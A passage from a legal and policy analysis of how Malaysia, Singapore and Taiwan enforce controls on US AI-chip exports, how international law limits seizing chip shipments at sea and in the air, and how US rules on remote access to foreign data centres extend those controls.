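Some details have changed since 2010. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* redefined which officers may enforce the original Act and who counts as a broker. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* describes 33 further amendments that the trade ministry proposed, with a target date of 1 January 2026.

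### The July 2025 rule on AI chips

On 14 July 2025, the ministry announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips would need a permit, effective immediately. The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025) reports that the ministry was still considering whether to add these chips to the strategic items list. In the meantime, it relied on section 12 of the Act, which covers unlisted goods.

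Under section 12, a trader who knows or has reason to believe that an unlisted item may serve a "restricted activity" must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it. The authorities then decide whether to allow the export and whether it needs a permit. A restricted activity is either an activity that supports weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them, or a transaction with someone engaged in such an activity.

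The ministry's formal directive differs from its announcement. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that the directive covers chips from any country, but requires notice only if the trader knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. The law firm thought the ministry might still demand notice for every shipment. An individual who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both.

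The difference could decide a case. Suppose a freight forwarder sends servers from Kuala Lumpur to a Chinese company that makes shopping apps. According to the announcement, the forwarder needs a permit, but under the directive it may not even have to give notice. The government could argue that the buyer also deals with weapons laboratories, but it would need evidence of a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. A connection with the Chinese army would not be enough by itself.

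A defendant might also argue that section 12 does not cover transit, because the 2010 bill's duty to give notice mentions only exports. The government could reply that the bill defined exporting as taking goods out of Malaysia, which would include goods that had only stopped there.

Malaysia is enforcing its own law, but that law incorporates American decisions. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that one of the directive's main categories mirrors the American entry for AI chips, 3A090. A permit application must also include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated. If BIS has refused that licence, the trader cannot complete the Malaysian application.

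Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act does not stop Chinese companies from using chips inside the country, so The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* exaggerates when it concludes that the permit rule effectively makes Malaysia an extension of American export controls. In 2025 the Malaysian government investigated reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia-equipped servers in Malaysia to develop AI. It found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

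### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting a warehouse in the airport's free zone found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. Bernama's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) gives their value as 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million. The paperwork described them as "computer components", and customs believed they were going to another Asian country. Officers seized all 72 and opened an investigation under section 12.

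They found another 30 servers in the free zone on 15 October. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that these were worth about $12 million and were also in transit from one Asian country to another, under a false description and without a permit. Customs linked both shipments to the same smuggling network. Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports at least five connected cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total.

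Each October server was worth more than twice as much as each June one, which suggests more powerful hardware. But customs has not disclosed the type of chip, the intended recipient or the destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

Customs has treated the missing permits as a breach of the law, which fits the ministry's announcement better than the wording of the directive. Defendants could contest that reading if the investigations lead to a trial. Prosecutors could instead use Malaysia's Customs Act, which punishes false declarations whatever the goods are for.

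### Singapore's rules and its fraud case

Singapore has stated its position more openly. In February 2025 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the country had no legal obligation to enforce other governments' unilateral export measures but would follow internationally agreed control regimes (Malay Mail, *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?*, 2025). He spoke after American officials began asking whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore.

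Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* reflects this position. It requires permits to export, tranship or bring in transit the strategic goods on Singapore's own list, which follows the international regimes. It also covers unlisted goods if the trader knows or suspects that they are for weapons of mass destruction. The American performance limits for AI chips do not come from the international regimes, so a shipment may need an American licence but no Singaporean permit. Customs officers can enforce the Act, and false declarations are a separate offence under Singapore's customs laws.

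In its main case about AI chips, Singapore has charged people with lying to suppliers, and has not used its strategic goods law or its customs laws. Police and customs officers arrested nine people in raids in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three of them with fraud. The home affairs minister said the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip, not an American request. He also said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but that Singapore did not know whether they had stayed there, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*.

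The alleged victims are Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean companies, allegedly told these suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the final user of the servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Police have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, on which Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds. Wei and three Aperia companies will contest all the charges, and his lawyers want the authorities to take account of "regulatory flux", The Straits Times reported in July 2026.

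On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person in the case, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offences. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that two companies he helped to run had bought 917 servers from Aperia International. Prosecutors say the purchases were money laundering because the companies had reason to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. They have now charged five people and six companies. Shi and the two companies return to court on 4 January 2027, and the other cases are pending. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed separately.

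Singapore can bring this case without enforcing American law, because a judge has to decide only whether the defendants lied to the suppliers, not whether BIS had jurisdiction over the servers. But the lie mattered because a supplier that ships controlled servers to the wrong user may face penalties under American law. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, the European Community complained that the United States was using private contracts to extend its export controls, and Singapore's prosecutors are in effect protecting similar contractual promises.

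Fraud law works only if somebody has deceived the supplier, so prosecutors may have no fraud to charge if the supplier's managers know where the servers are going. This is a realistic possibility. American prosecutors have charged Super Micro's co-founder and two others with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. These are accusations, and Super Micro is also among the alleged victims in Singapore.

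Geography also limits what Singapore can enforce. Malay Mail reports that 22% of Nvidia's third-quarter billings went to Singapore, but less than 1% of its revenue came from products that physically arrived there. Its customs officers cannot seize servers that a Singaporean office buys for delivery elsewhere.

### Taiwan's forgery case

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic high-tech commodities, and the government bases its list of them largely on the European Union's list of dual-use goods. The government also keeps a list of restricted foreign organisations, and added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to it in June 2025. Taiwan enforces its own controls, although they increasingly resemble the American ones.

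In Taiwan, exporting strategic goods without a permit is a crime mainly when the goods go to a "restricted area". The government has traditionally treated mainland China as a restricted area only for certain goods, chiefly chipmaking equipment. This may explain why prosecutors have relied on other offences in Taiwan's main AI chip case.

In May 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung had 12 locations searched and sought to detain three people. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raids 12 locations in its first formal crackdown* reports that the three allegedly forged shipping documents for about 50 Super Micro servers bound for China, Hong Kong and Macau. The case grew over the summer, and prosecutors announced indictments on 24 August, though Tom's Hardware later dated the indictments to September.

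Nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, face charges in Taiwan. Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, reports that the group allegedly produced false papers showing that 130 servers would stay in Taiwan. Of these, 74 reached Chinese buyers through places including Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56, whose papers listed Japan as the destination.

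Eight defendants face charges of forgery and breach of trust, and the ninth faces a separate charge of siphoning money from a distributor. That is probably why the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) includes only eight.

Breach of trust covers people who betray an employer or client whose affairs they manage, so it suits cases involving a supplier's own staff. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language report, says prosecutors allege that the employees knew their companies' strict rules on exports to China and helped to mislead the companies about where the servers would go. As in Singapore, the American controls matter because companies have built them into their own procedures. The Taiwanese investigation was independent of the American one.

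### Incentives, staff and American pressure

A transit state may have little reason of its own to stop these chips. It earns money from trade, and the military threat that worries the United States may not worry a country like Malaysia. Wong notes in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that data centres have drawn billions in investment to Malaysia, including from Microsoft, Google and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A government could lose Chinese customers if it searches too strictly, or access to Nvidia's chips if it searches too little.

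Malaysia introduced its permit requirement under American pressure, according to the Associated Press, and an analyst told Wong that the ministry was trying to keep Malaysia from becoming a target of chip controls. The US State Department also helped run a workshop in October 2025, with room for 40 people, to teach freight forwarders their new legal duties, according to MITI's *Announcements* (2025).

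Such pressure does not make a Malaysian seizure unlawful. International law invalidates treaties that a state obtains by threatening force, but it does not generally treat economic pressure the same way, and Malaysia remains free to repeal its rule. But the pressure makes enforcement less reliable, because enforcement then depends on current US policy. Once the United States was willing to license some H200 sales to China, a transit state could reasonably ask why its officers should spend time looking for similar chips.

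Customs officers have other work, including catching drug smugglers. Five days after the June seizure, officers at the same airport found 4,760 vape cartridges, which they believed contained methamphetamine, hidden inside computer casings. The sender had declared them as computer spare parts. A box with that description may hold drugs, smuggled servers or ordinary spare parts, and officers cannot open every box.

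Malaysia's permit system relies on traders to declare that their goods are strategic items, as MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* explains, but smugglers do not declare them. Officers therefore had to find the smuggled goods among a large volume of trade. Taiwan exported computer systems worth $1.87 billion to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Most of this trade may well have been legal, since the figure includes laptops and servers for Malaysian data centres. The five linked Malaysian cases involved about $25 million, equal to a little over 1% of that month's shipments.

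The results so far support a modest version of the view. Malaysia and Taiwan have stopped servers that American officers could not have seized, and Singapore has frozen assets that American courts might have struggled to reach. But 74 of the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case reached their buyers, and Singapore's prosecution began after the servers had left. Tom's Hardware dates the Californian businessman's alleged shipments through Malaysia and Singapore to 2023 and 2024, before Malaysia introduced its permit rule.

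### The licence requirement for five countries

In November 2026 the United States began to rely less on transit states. BIS now requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. A&O Shearman explain that BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and that the Commerce Secretary may add countries after consulting other officials. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

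American lawmakers had already urged the White House in early 2025 to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, and had singled out Singapore, according to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*.

The licence requirement could strengthen transit states' weak incentives to enforce. When BIS reviews an application, it considers the destination's own export controls and its cooperation with the United States. A government that searches free zones and prosecutes smugglers can therefore hope for easier licences for its data-centre companies, which gives it a reason to keep enforcing the rules even when Washington is not asking it to.

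How well this works depends on whether governments believe BIS will reward them. Malaysia had required permits for 16 months and announced its second large seizure less than three weeks before BIS published the new rule, but BIS still put it on the list. A seizure can count as evidence of good enforcement or as evidence that smugglers favour the airport. Taiwan and Japan are not on the list, although the 74 servers in the Keelung case left from Taiwan and some passed through Japan. The exemption for American companies may also cause resentment, since it gives them an advantage over local data centres that have broken no rules.

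The new requirement covers some deliveries that transit states would let through, such as the hypothetical shipment to the Malaysian data centre. The servers stay in Malaysia, so nobody exports them or takes them through in transit. The Strategic Trade Act does not control imports, and renting the servers' capacity to a Chinese developer is not in itself restricted. Unless the importer lied to Malaysian customs, officers at the airport would probably have no grounds to seize the servers, even though the delivery broke American law.

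Malaysia could close part of the gap by adding AI chips to its strategic items list. Every export of them would then need a permit, whether or not anyone suspected a link to weapons. But to stop the hypothetical delivery, Malaysia would have to control imports or the use of chips inside the country, which would restrict the data-centre industry it has been trying to attract.

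## The view that shipments should be interdicted under international agreement

Malaysian customs officers cannot stop servers that bypass Malaysia and are flown to a country with weaker controls. Some researchers therefore want states to agree on who may have AI chips and jointly refuse to supply anyone else. A few would also let states interdict chips that get round the refusal, by stopping, diverting or seizing them on the way to the buyer.

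No international agreement to interdict AI chip shipments exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes international proposals on computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that the technology they most need for verification is the least mature.

### Proposals to deny chips to outsiders

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material to other states unless the material is under international safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found to regulate AI development properly. A state that later complied could start buying again.

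The agreement would need few members at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain. Belfield expects withholding chips from states outside the agreement to work, because chips go out of date within a few years and a state cannot rely on a stockpile. He accepts that the scheme would encourage smuggling, and that excluded states might resent it as some resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for separating nuclear powers from everyone else.

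Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) contains a similar plan, in which signatories use export controls to keep high-end hardware from non-signatories and offer each other technical help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that members could export chips with built-in mechanisms that prove how the buyer uses them, instead of refusing every sale.

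These plans work mainly by withholding supply, which is easier than seizure because it needs no new power over foreign ships or aircraft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists seizing illicit chips as a way to enforce limits after a violation, and compares it to collecting unpaid tax. But a customs service lacks the power over a foreign ship in the Indian Ocean that a tax authority has over a taxpayer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) leaves enforcement aside, although its method of locating chips depends on somebody preventing smuggling.

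### A draft treaty with a power to seize

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

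Under the draft, a technical body would track chips from the factory and have to approve every transfer. Members would give it 14 days' notice of each transfer, and inspectors could watch the chips move. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a "presumption of denial". Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The 91 baseboards that BIS detained in New Jersey held 728 H200s, about 45 times that limit.

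Members could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials could meanwhile search vehicles leaving the site. But the decision would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Council would also need consensus to decide whether a member had violated the treaty and should give up its chips.

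Article XII would let a member take "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions include "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters", sabotage and military strikes. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The Council would review each one, but a member would not need its approval beforehand. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

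Two provisions broaden this power. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so the presumption could cover a developer who used enough computing power to train an ordinary chatbot. Protective Actions could also target states that never joined the treaty or had left it.

Scher and colleagues do not explain how a member would board a ship or force an aircraft to land, or who would compensate the owner after a mistake. Their treaty could change the rights of its members, but a treaty ordinarily creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. Members would have only the powers that international law already gives them against everyone else.

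### Ships on the high seas

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the flag state, the country in which a ship's owner has registered it, almost exclusive authority over the ship on the high seas. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of its rules on navigation as customary law. Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of these things:

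- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- It is carrying slaves.
- It is making unauthorised radio or television broadcasts, and the warship's country is among those with jurisdiction over them.
- It has no nationality.
- It has the same nationality as the warship, whatever flag it flies.

A suspected breach of one country's export law does not entitle that country to board a foreign ship on the high seas without permission. If the United States learned that a Liberian ship was carrying unlicensed H200s across the Pacific, it would have to ask Liberia for permission to board. American officials also claim that a ship's master can consent to a visit, but many states disagree, and even in the American view such consent does not by itself allow arrest or seizure.

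A ship keeps this protection in the exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, because the flag state retains its authority over customs matters there. A coastal state has more power within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Malaysia can board a ship that has just left one of its ports, but it has much less right to interfere with one that is only passing through its waters. In the Strait of Malacca, foreign ships have a right of passage that Malaysia and Indonesia may not suspend.

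The *So San* case shows that a right to board a ship may not be enough to stop its cargo. In December 2002, a Spanish frigate acting on American intelligence stopped the cargo ship in the Arabian Sea. It was flying no flag, so the Spanish could board it to check its nationality. They found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought them. The White House concluded that international law did not forbid the delivery, and the United States let the ship continue within two days.

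A boarding party that found AI servers would face the same difficulty. No treaty prohibits Chinese companies from buying them, and an American licence requirement does not give the United States the right to seize them from a foreign ship at sea.

### Aircraft in flight

Smugglers are more likely to send chips by air. Aircraft carry less than 1% of world trade by weight but about a third by value, according to the airline industry, and AI servers are valuable enough to justify the cost of air freight.

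The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. No state is sovereign over the high seas, and no equivalent of Article 110 lets a fighter pilot stop a cargo aircraft there to check its papers. Much of the hypothetical shipment's flight from Taiwan to Malaysia would be over the South China Sea, where the United States would have no right to force the aircraft down.

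A country has more options once an aircraft enters its airspace. Article 16 of the Chicago Convention lets officials search a foreign aircraft when it lands or departs, provided they do not cause unreasonable delay. Charter flights may generally cross a member state's territory without prior permission, but the state can require them to land. Scheduled services need permission, which many states have given each other in a separate agreement.

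Article 35 could matter most for chips. It forbids airlines to carry "munitions of war" over a country without its permission, and lets the country ban other articles for reasons of public order and safety. A country could use it to forbid aircraft to carry unlicensed AI chips over its territory, provided the same ban applied to its own airlines on international flights. It would have to explain how the chips endangered public order or safety. It would also need good intelligence to find the shipments, because an air waybill may describe servers as computer parts.

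In October 2012, Turkey used its authority over its airspace to stop a Syrian airliner flying from Moscow to Damascus. Turkish fighters forced the plane to land in Ankara, where officials removed part of the cargo. Turkey said the plane was carrying military equipment. Russia replied that the cargo consisted of dual-use radar parts, which no international convention banned. Turkey let the passengers leave but kept the cargo. A dispute over AI servers could be similar.

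A state may order some civil aircraft to land, but it may not shoot at them if they refuse. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which governments adopted after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It allows a state to order a landing if an aircraft is above its territory without authority, or if there are reasonable grounds to think the aircraft is being used for a purpose inconsistent with the convention's aims. It is unclear whether smuggling chips is such a purpose. If the pilot ignores the order, the state can complain to the country that registered the aircraft or ask for the aircraft to be seized at the next airport.

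### The *BBC China* and the Proliferation Security Initiative

The release of the *So San* embarrassed the United States, and in May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Its members cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. They promise to search suspicious ships under their own flags, to consider letting others do so, and to act against suspicious cargo in their ports and airspace. More than 100 states have endorsed the initiative, but China has not. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, lists Malaysia as the 103rd state to endorse it, in April 2014.

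The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a political commitment that gives no one a new right to board ships. Members promise to act within national and international law, so its main practical value is in helping them share intelligence and make decisions quickly.

In October 2003, American and British intelligence services learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship flying the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, was carrying parts for uranium centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. The two governments turned to Germany rather than board the ship at sea, and Germany asked the owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed thousands of parts, which a Malaysian factory had made. In December, Libya announced that it was giving up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. American officials later presented the interception as the first great success of the Proliferation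 Security Initiative, although some people involved said the operation had begun separately.

The Spanish had to use force to reach the *So San*'s cargo, and then had no legal ground to keep it. By contrast, the owner of the *BBC China* had a reputation and a business to protect, and took the cargo to a country that could inspect it under its own law. A cargo airline that depends on American customers might do the same with a shipment of chips, and BIS's power to order cargo back relies on similar pressure. This method fails when the owner is part of the smuggling network or no port on the route will help.

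To make consent quicker, the United States signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states between 2004 and 2010, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under the Liberian agreement, American officials send a request with the evidence for their suspicion. If Liberia acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, the officials may board. The flag state keeps primary authority over the ship and cargo after the search, and the agreement allows claims for unjustified loss caused by the boarding.

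### Why weapons agreements rarely cover chips

The boarding agreements cover weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials. "Related" is potentially broad, but the equipment or technology must be destined for use in making, using or delivering such weapons. A server bound for a nuclear weapons laboratory would qualify, but one bound for a company that trains chatbots would not, even if the company's models might one day help somebody design a pathogen.

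A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on unlawful acts at sea (the SUA Convention) has a similar limit. It requires its parties to make it a crime to carry by ship equipment, software or technology that contributes significantly to the design, manufacture or delivery of a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. AI chips could fit that description, but the offender must intend them to serve that purpose. A shipping clerk who knows only that the buyer lacks an American licence does not have that intention.

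The protocol also sets out a boarding procedure, under which the flag state must normally consent to each request. A flag state can declare in advance that others may board if it does not answer within four hours. The boarding state is liable for damage if its suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them. The 2010 Beijing Convention creates a comparable crime for air cargo but does not give states a similar power to stop aircraft.

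UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to control their own territory and exports, but it does not authorise them to board ships. Malaysia cited the resolution when it defended its licensing of AI chips. The resolution's definition of related materials covers items on national control lists only if they could be used for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery.

The UN Security Council can authorise states to interdict shipments, and its decisions bind even states that have joined no other agreement. Its resolutions on North Korea require states to inspect cargo to and from the country in their ports and airports. They also call on states to inspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent, and a flag state that refuses must send the ship to a suitable port. The Council went further on Libya in 2016, when it authorised states to inspect ships suspected of breaking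 the arms embargo once they had made good-faith efforts to obtain the flag state's consent.

Even that authority has proved difficult to use. In November 2020, German sailors boarded the Turkish cargo ship *Roseline A* on its way to Libya after Turkey had not answered a request within four hours. Turkey then objected, and the Germans ended the search. A resolution on AI chips would first have to pass the Council, where China has a veto and would be unlikely to approve boardings aimed at its own developers. China might accept rules on terrorist groups, or on a small state outside a treaty that China had joined.

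### Recent boardings at sea

Several boardings and seizures in 2025 and 2026 tested how far states can go without a treaty or a Security Council resolution covering the cargo. Most involved tankers carrying oil in defiance of sanctions.

| Date | Ship and place | Who acted | Legal ground claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *Boracay*, off western France | France | Doubts about the ship's nationality |
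| November 2025 | *Talara*, near the Strait of Hormuz | Iran | An Iranian court order over unauthorised cargo |
| November 2025 | Cargo ship from China to Iran, Indian Ocean | United States | None made public |
| December 2025 | *Skipper*, off Venezuela | United States | False Guyanese flag and an American court warrant |
| January 2026 | *Marinera*, North Atlantic | United States | No nationality after flying a false flag, and an American court warrant |
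| January 2026 | *Grinch*, western Mediterranean | France | Suspected false flag, under Article 110 |

France and the United States relied mainly on the ships' flags, because breaking another country's sanctions is not a ground for boarding under Article 110. A false flag can leave a ship without nationality, which allows other states to inspect it. The United States treats such ships as subject to any state's jurisdiction, while other states think the boarding state needs a further connection before it can seize the cargo or prosecute the crew.

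An American court warrant lets officers act under American law, but it cannot replace the consent of a foreign flag state. The nationality of the *Marinera* therefore mattered. The ship was called the *Bella 1* when the US Coast Guard first tried to board it in December. During the chase, the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia added the ship to its register. Russia argued that no state could use force against a ship properly registered in another state. The law of the sea convention forbids a ship to change flags during a voyage unless there is a real change of ownership or registry, so the dispute depends partly on whether the new registration was genuine.

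The boarding in the Indian Ocean most closely resembles a chip interdiction. Unnamed officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that American special forces removed and destroyed dual-use components that Iran could have put into conventional weapons, and let the ship go. The United States might have had the flag state's consent, or relied on UN sanctions against Iran that Western governments considered restored in September 2025. China and Russia rejected that restoration. The American government identified neither the ship's flag nor the legal basis for the boarding, so the case is weak evidence of what the law permits.

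Sanctioned oil needs whole ships, and reputable registries often refuse them, which exposed many of the tankers. Chip smugglers can avoid this problem because a few pallets of servers fit in a container on a properly registered ship or in the hold of a scheduled flight.

### War, countermeasures and force

Navies have much wider legal powers during an armed conflict between states. A state at war may stop and search neutral merchant ships for contraband, meaning goods bound for enemy territory that could help the enemy fight. AI chips for a military laboratory would easily qualify, and chips for a civilian company might qualify if the armed forces could use them. The warring state should publish a list of contraband goods, and a prize court decides whether the state may keep captured cargo. The state may also order neutral civil aircraft to land for inspection.

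A blockade closes an enemy coast to ships of every country, whatever they are carrying. The blockading state must announce it, enforce it effectively and apply it impartially. The United Nations' 1974 definition of aggression lists blockading another state's ports as an act of aggression, so a state needs a lawful ground such as self-defence before imposing a blockade. In December 2025 President Trump called his campaign against sanctioned tankers trading with Venezuela a blockade, but a measure against selected ships looks more like sanctions enforcement than a blockade in the legal sense.

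None of these powers is available in peacetime, and an export dispute does not create a state of war. The United States could take countermeasures against China only if China breached a duty it owed the United States, and buying chips breaches none. If China joined a chip treaty and broke it, the United States could suspend some of its own obligations to China. It still could not use force as a countermeasure, and boarding a Liberian ship would violate the rights of Liberia, which might have done nothing wrong.

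The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Lawyers disagree about whether boarding a single merchant ship counts as force under the Charter or only as unlawful policing. One international tribunal set a low threshold in 2007, when it held that Suriname's navy had threatened force in 2000 by ordering a Canadian company's oil rig to leave waters that Guyana also claimed.

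Scher and colleagues justify the Protective Actions in their draft as self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments accept that a state may act shortly before an attack that is plainly coming. A shipment of chips is much further from an attack, because somebody would still have to install the chips, use them to train a model, and then lose control of it or turn it against others. Scher and colleagues argue that waiting would be fatal, because nobody could reverse the creation of a hostile superintelligence. But this argument requires a right to prevent dangers long before they are imminent, which most states reject. The precedents they cite include the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which many governments condemned as illegal.

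### What a clause on chips would need

A workable clause could borrow from the boarding agreements. Each member would agree in advance that others may board its ships on reasonable suspicion, perhaps once a request to board has gone unanswered for two or four hours. Because chips travel by air, members would also have to promise to search suspicious aircraft when they land, and to require airlines on their own registers to return or surrender a shipment on request.

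The clause would need a list of items, because officers cannot decide at sea whether a processor is dangerous. Total processing performance is a convenient measure, and Scher and colleagues already use it to define their limit of 16 H100s. A limit on total computing power is harder to apply in transit than a limit on each chip, because a smuggler could divide the chips among several flights. Even a crate of two eight-chip H100 servers would only reach the limit, not exceed it.

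Someone would also have to decide that a shipment violated the treaty before officers could confiscate it. If that decision required the accused state's consent, it could never go against a major power. If each member could decide alone, a government might use the treaty to disrupt a commercial rival. One solution would be to let officers hold a shipment for a few days on reasonable suspicion while an independent panel decided whether the members could keep it. The states involved could be excluded from the panel's vote.

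Compensation would discourage careless boardings, and the law of the sea already requires it when suspicions under Article 110 prove unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify them. The sums can be large. In 1997 Guinea fired on and seized the *Saiga*, a tanker that had sold fuel to fishing boats outside Guinea's territorial waters, for breaking its customs law. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled the arrest unlawful and awarded the flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, about $2.1 million. Mistakenly delaying AI servers could cost more, since a data centre loses income every day they are late.

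The clause could do much less against non-members. Members could refuse to sell them chips, forbid their own carriers to deliver them and search cargo that entered their territory. They could not give themselves a right to board a non-member's ships on the high seas unless the Security Council authorised it, though they could board ships with no nationality. A treaty without China would therefore leave Chinese ships and aircraft out of reach on and over the high seas, and it could not stop chips that a Chinese factory delivered to a Chinese data centre by road.

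## The view that the use of chips should be controlled, not only their movement

Customs searches and boarding agreements can stop a cargo of AI chips, but a developer can rent chips in another country without having them shipped. Supporters of controls on use therefore want the law to cover how data centres use chips after they arrive. The United States adopted this approach on 19 November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

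### Renting instead of importing

Remote access means using chips over a network without possessing them. A developer in Beijing can send its programs and training data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and download the result. The model is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owned. Malaysian customs officers have nothing to seize, because the servers entered the country legally and stay there.

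National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the American export controls of October 2023 covered chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention selling it computing power as a service. Such companies therefore appeared free to rent the best chips, though they could not lawfully buy them. Demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of them. Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China, but a company that could apparently rent them legally had little reason to risk smuggling them.

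The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once advised that providing computing power was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) confirms that BIS still did not treat cloud services as exports in January 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express power over remote access, but it has not become law, and lawyers dispute whether BIS could act without it.

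The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, argued that China could use the cloud to get around the controls on physical exports. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China, but its rental business would serve its Chinese customers even if no chips left Malaysia.

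BIS had already taken smaller steps. When it eased its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. In separate guidance, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies' operations outside China. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

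Controlling the use of chips has a practical advantage over controlling their movement, because an operator can end a customer's access in minutes, whereas a government may never recover a smuggled server. But this control works only if the operator knows who the customer is and is willing to lose the business.

### How section 744.24 works

The new rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

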